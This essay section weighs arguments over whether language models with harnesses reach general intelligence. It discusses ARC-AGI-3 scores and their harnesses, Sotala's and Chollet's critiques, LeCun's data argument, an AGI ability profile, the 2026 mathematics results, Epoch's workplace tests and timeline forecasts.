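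The tests of recursive language models by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab did include a model on its own. Adding a coding agent greatly improved GPT-5's results on collections of code that were often too long for its context window, but helped much less on a counting task whose text fitted. On a task that involved comparing pairs of items in a text that also fitted, GPT-5 scored close to zero both alone and in the coding agent. It scored far higher in a harness that stored the text as a variable, although the coding agent also let it run code.

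## Arguments over whether this route reaches general intelligence

A general intelligence would have to handle tasks that nobody has thought of yet, which a benchmark cannot include. The debate about language models is therefore also about how they learn, where they fail and how quickly those failures disappear.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

One argument that language models are enough goes like this:

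1. Training teaches a model to predict text about nearly everything people do.
2. To predict that text very well, a model has to represent whatever produced it, such as the rules of a game or a character's motives.
3. A model that represents all of this can also reason about it.
4. Therefore, a model that predicts text well enough is generally intelligent.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrates the second premise with a detective novel. If a model can predict the murderer's name when the detective is about to reveal it, the model must have followed the plot.

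Prediction can produce this kind of representation. MAV, the transformer trained on game records, tracked moves accurately even on random chess boards, which it could hardly have done by remembering games.

But a model can predict well and still miss things that matter. A novel has perhaps 90,000 words, so a model that got every murderer's name wrong would have almost the same average score. A model could predict random games of Aguilar Martín's altered board game very well without knowing the tiebreak rule, because the rule seldom affected them. Developers now also reward models for correct final answers, which in effect gives the murderer's name more weight than the other words. This helps most where a program can check the answer. The argument makes it plausible that a perfect predictor of human writing would be very intelligent, but it gives no way to tell how close training will come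 to producing one.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is based on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built in what people knew about the problem, which helped until search and learning did better by using more computation. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so if the pattern holds, bigger models with more training will outperform hand-designed memory and planning modules.

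The ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning about unfamiliar rules, have followed this pattern fairly closely. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing in advance. It maps the situations it has reached and the actions that connect them, and uses the map to explore systematically. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six preview games, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything in a larger set of these games without such a program. The two sets differ, so the comparison is inexact.

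*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a hand-built puzzle solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33 percent on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark with still images, at less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard, better than either alone. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles.

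Sutton's bitter lesson counts against adding elaborate modules to a language model, but not against adding memory or tools, because searching a log and running code are also general methods that benefit from more computation. In arguing for continual learning, Sutton himself makes clear that he thinks language models lack something essential.

The generality of language model training is also debatable. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that labs were paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions with model answers and reasoning. He compared this to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders had specialists write their knowledge as rules. On this view, some of the hand-designed knowledge has moved from the program into the training data. Patel has since shortened his forecast timelines considerably, but his observation still complicates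 any claim that computation alone produced the models' abilities.

### Skills that have moved into the model

A related argument is that models have absorbed skills that once needed a harness, and will keep doing so until the harness adds nothing. The claim about the past is sound. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the ARC Prize Foundation's interactive benchmark, describes how this happened with written reasoning. Outside researchers first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by building their own prompts around it. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and sold the result as o1, a model that reasons without such prompting. The foundation expects models to absorb the best general ideas from today's harnesses in the same way.

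In such cases, the model itself acquires a skill. A model can learn when to take a note and what to write in it, but the note still has to be stored somewhere after the context window is cleared. A model can also learn when to run a program, but something still has to run the program.

A system that appears to be a model working alone may still have a harness hidden from its users. Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a reply. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models no tools in its official tests, but it acknowledges that a company may be using tools behind its API, where outsiders cannot see them.

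### Sotala's surprising failures

Kaj Sotala drew a general conclusion from failures like the sliding-tile puzzle. The argument in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* has these steps:

1. Language models fail at simple tasks that they ought to manage, given what else they can do.
2. A little training on any one of these tasks would fix it, so the problem is that the models' existing training doesn't carry over.
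3. A general intelligence has to recognise when a situation is new and adapt to it.
4. Therefore, language models probably need further breakthroughs to get there.

Many of Sotala's examples come from writing fiction with Claude. In one story, Claude suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, although they had the legal authority to walk in. In another, a character left a jacket in a closet and later touched an item in its pocket. In a third, set on a planet where most people were hundreds of years old, Claude gave a young character decades or centuries of experience. It once did this only about 1,000 tokens after the text had stated the character's age, so a longer context window would not have helped.

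Sotala attributes this to models applying a familiar pattern without checking whether it fits. For example, these investigators posed as inspectors because undercover investigators in fiction often do. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, a later post that builds on Sotala's examples, compares this to sleepwalking.

Seth Herd replied that people generalise badly too. Students who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to use the method when its names and appearance change. People get around this by thinking carefully and remembering what they worked out, and Herd expected agents with memory to do the same without any breakthrough. Another reader tried the sliding-tile puzzle while writing out every thought as text, as a model must. This reader lost track of pieces and corrected several mistakes before finding a 15-move solution, which suggests that working in text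 caused some of the models' trouble.

In the original post, Sotala was about 70 percent confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. Sotala lowered this to 30 percent at most during the discussion, after noticing that a model could learn general habits, such as checking whether anything it has written contradicts an earlier statement. Sotala also said that transformers might well reach general intelligence, but only after "at least a few breakthroughs more".

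Sotala claimed that if later models solved these tasks, their success would be no evidence that they could reach general intelligence. This is reasonable for a published test, because developers may train later models on it, though it may sound like a way to avoid ever being wrong. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a model generalises well. If it does, it will pass an unfamiliar test 90 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, 30 percent. A pass should raise your estimate from 50 to 75 percent, and a failure should lower it to 12.5 percent. If the developers have trained the model on the test, it will almost certainly pass either way, so you learn almost nothing from the result.

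If failing unfamiliar tests counts as evidence against language models, then solving private puzzles and open mathematical problems must count in their favour, since these are unfamiliar tests or close to it.

Sotala also predicted that models would keep getting better scores in mathematics, programming and logic "while failing to produce much in the way of novel results". The mathematical results models produced in 2026 have refuted that. The prediction that odd failures would continue has been more accurate. *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* describes mistakes by Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, that a good high-school student would spot. The user who reported them kept finding them even after building agents to check the model's work. Such reports show that these failures happen, but not how often, or whether they still happen in the newest models.

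### Chollet and learning something new

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, considers how efficiently a system learns more important than what it can already do. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation define general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *ARC-AGI-3*, they argue as follows:

1. Reasoning models do well in a field if their training covered it thoroughly and if something can check their answers exactly.
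2. People can reason about unfamiliar things without such preparation.
3. General intelligence requires this ability.
4. Therefore, current models are not generally intelligent.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with games that the foundation's studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

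The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions the model used with the number a capable human needed:

level score = (human's actions / model's actions)²

If the human took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model gets 25 percent. If the model took 100, it would get 1 percent, but the foundation stops a model after five times the human's number of actions. Each level's score is capped, and later levels count for more. A total of 63 percent can therefore mean that a model left many levels unfinished, or finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the human.

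The human standard is fairly demanding. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two completed it. The statement that humans can solve all of the games therefore doesn't mean that one person could solve them all.

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent, and the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Scores rose enormously within months:

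| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The last three rows come from Faisal's December report. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Astra turned each game into a short list of logical rules and created its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves.

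These results are strong evidence against the argument's conclusion as it stood in March. Astra had to discover the rules of games that the foundation had kept private, and it needed no more attempts than a person. It didn't update its weights while playing.

Some doubts remain about Astra's 99.9 percent score. The foundation counts actions in the game but not computation, and the run cost about $340 per game. A model may also have practised on thousands of artificial games of the same general type. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3's written reasoning used the right colour for each number in an ARC-AGI puzzle when the prompt hadn't said which colour each number stood for. No one has reported a comparable sign for Astra. A 20-minute game also doesn't test whether a model can learn on the job.

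Chollet's foundation has always said that it will replace each benchmark as models catch up. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones. Few people invent much, so this may be a harder standard than ARC-AGI-3, where most people could learn one of the games.

### What the harness does in ARC-AGI-3

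The two columns of scores differ because of memory. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other harness also keeps its reasoning. At high reasoning effort, keeping the reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 54.8 to 99.9 percent. More effort raised its score with the standard harness from 38.6 percent at medium to 62.7 percent at the maximum, but made no real difference with the other harness. A model that loses its reasoning after each move probably has to spend effort working things out again.

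OpenAI had found the same with an older model. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

Neither of these harnesses contains any advice about the games. A harness written for specific games can produce even larger gains, but those gains don't carry over to other games. When the foundation tested a harness from Duke University with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game but stayed at 0 in another game. The researchers who built harnesses for this test had seen only three of the public games, and their designs did far better on the games they knew. The foundation leaves such harnesses out of its official results because the score would partly measure the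 intelligence of the people who wrote them.

A smaller model can also do well with general-purpose files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open Qwen model on a single graphics card. Agents tried a few actions at a time and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that lasted from one context window to the next. The best entry scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the files alone don't explain the score.

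These results favour a model that runs in a simple loop and keeps a lasting record of its work over a bare model, which loses any reasoning that leaves its context window. They give little support to elaborate planning modules.

### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that text is too limited a source for learning general intelligence, which requires an understanding of how the physical world behaves. Animals and young children get this understanding from continuous experience without reading, and he considers predicting discrete tokens a poor way to learn it. In his view, a machine should learn from video and other sensory data, and should predict what will happen in abstract terms without filling in every detail. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to build such systems.

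LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly a sixtieth as much.

The difference in useful information must be much smaller than that, because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next, while people write text largely to tell each other things they don't already know. People blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, though they still learn from touch, hearing and movement. LeCun has also underestimated text before. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering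 such questions correctly within about a year.

Performance on ARC-AGI-3 only partly answers LeCun's argument. It shows that a language model can build a model of an unfamiliar world from what happens when it acts. But each picture of that world is a grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours, about two kilobytes of data, and nothing moves until the player acts. A real kitchen, by contrast, is continuous and keeps changing while the cook thinks. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for robots, and matters less if general intelligence means only the ability to do mental work.

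### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use that narrower meaning. They define AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and they leave out physical abilities. Their test follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of results on human ability tests. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10 percent:

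| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The memory tests include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend and following a balance sheet format that the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on these tests, although it improved in seven other areas. It also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which is part of retrieving knowledge.

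GPT-5 is well over a year old, so its total score is a poor guide to current models. For instance, it failed a card-sorting test like the one described earlier, but GPT-6 Astra would probably do better. Better training can't raise a bare model's zero for long-term memory, but an agent with a folder of notes could pass many of the memory tests. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, regards long context windows and outside retrieval as ways to "fake persistence", so someone with that view would still give the agent a zero.

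Reynolds also objects to weighting every ability equally. A system that could never store a new memory might then score 90 percent, and Reynolds doubts that it should be called generally intelligent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore rescores the same results with methods that don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the result zero unless the researcher replaces it with a tiny number. This method overcorrects. If GPT-5's memory score rose from zero to a tenth of the maximum, its ordinary total would rise from 57 to 58 percent, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49 percent. Choosing between the formulas means assuming either that lasting memory is one ability among ten or that all the others require it, and test results can't show which assumption is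 right.

### The mathematics of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

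The single-prompt results are the best evidence yet of what a model can do with little organisation around it, because nobody divided the problems into steps or told the model which method to try. The results don't prove that the model worked unaided, since the prompts don't show what tools it had or how many attempts it made before answering.

The Navier–Stokes result took a much larger operation. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI published a proof that they can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of work. No single context window could hold more than a tiny part of that work, so the agents must have had some way to divide the problem and pass on results.

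It is hard to tell how much this way of organising the agents added. To find out, someone would have to give the same amount of computation to one agent, or to 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, the agents invented less than it appears.

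Both achievements are strong evidence against the view that language models only recombine familiar solutions. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because mathematics suits these models unusually well. Its literature is large and mostly in text. A problem often fits on a page and doesn't change while the model works on it, and a computer can check a finished proof. Mathematics therefore meets both conditions that Chollet's foundation gave for success, thorough training and exact checking. The best model also varies among the subjects AI is good at. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming.

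### Ordinary work at a research institute

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work that is much harder to check. It gave them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to people. In October 2026, the two leading models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

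A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. A model can average 82 percent and never meet the employee standard if each piece of its work is mostly good but has a fault that an editor wouldn't accept.

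In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These failings had little to do with the length of the context window. The models' preference for their own work makes the other failings harder to fix with more software, because a harness that asks a model to review and improve its work depends on the model's judgement. It also limits how much a model could learn from its own experience.

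The tests cover only one organisation, Epoch, whose staff set the standard and did the grading. The staff know from experience what Epoch considers a good chart or a promising project, while a model has to work this out from the instructions and files. Some of the gap could therefore come from missing experience, which better notes or further training might supply. Still, it is striking that models that can help to settle famous open problems can't yet produce a report that Epoch would accept from an employee. Unlike a proof, a research plan can't be judged on correctness alone, because it can be correct in every detail and still not be worth carrying out.

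People disagree about what to call such a system. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

### Forecasts

Most of the prominent forecasts from late 2026 predict general intelligence soon, but their definitions of it vary. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, said in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. Its members give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They base this mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

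Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, will arrive before 2028. This is a much lower bar than beating top experts. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI in two to three years but has a demanding test in mind. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

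Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that a rapid feedback loop produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Anson Ho of Epoch tried to automate his own job in February 2026. The models failed every task he gave them, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

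Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive can change quickly. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI, said in January 2026 that the predicted dates had moved much closer after the first reasoning models, then much further away in the second half of 2025. They have since moved closer again, largely in response to the year's results.

An early date for general intelligence also doesn't imply that today's kind of model is enough, since faster AI research might produce successors that learn differently. Someone could expect general intelligence in 2028 and still agree with Sotala that it requires a few breakthroughs first.
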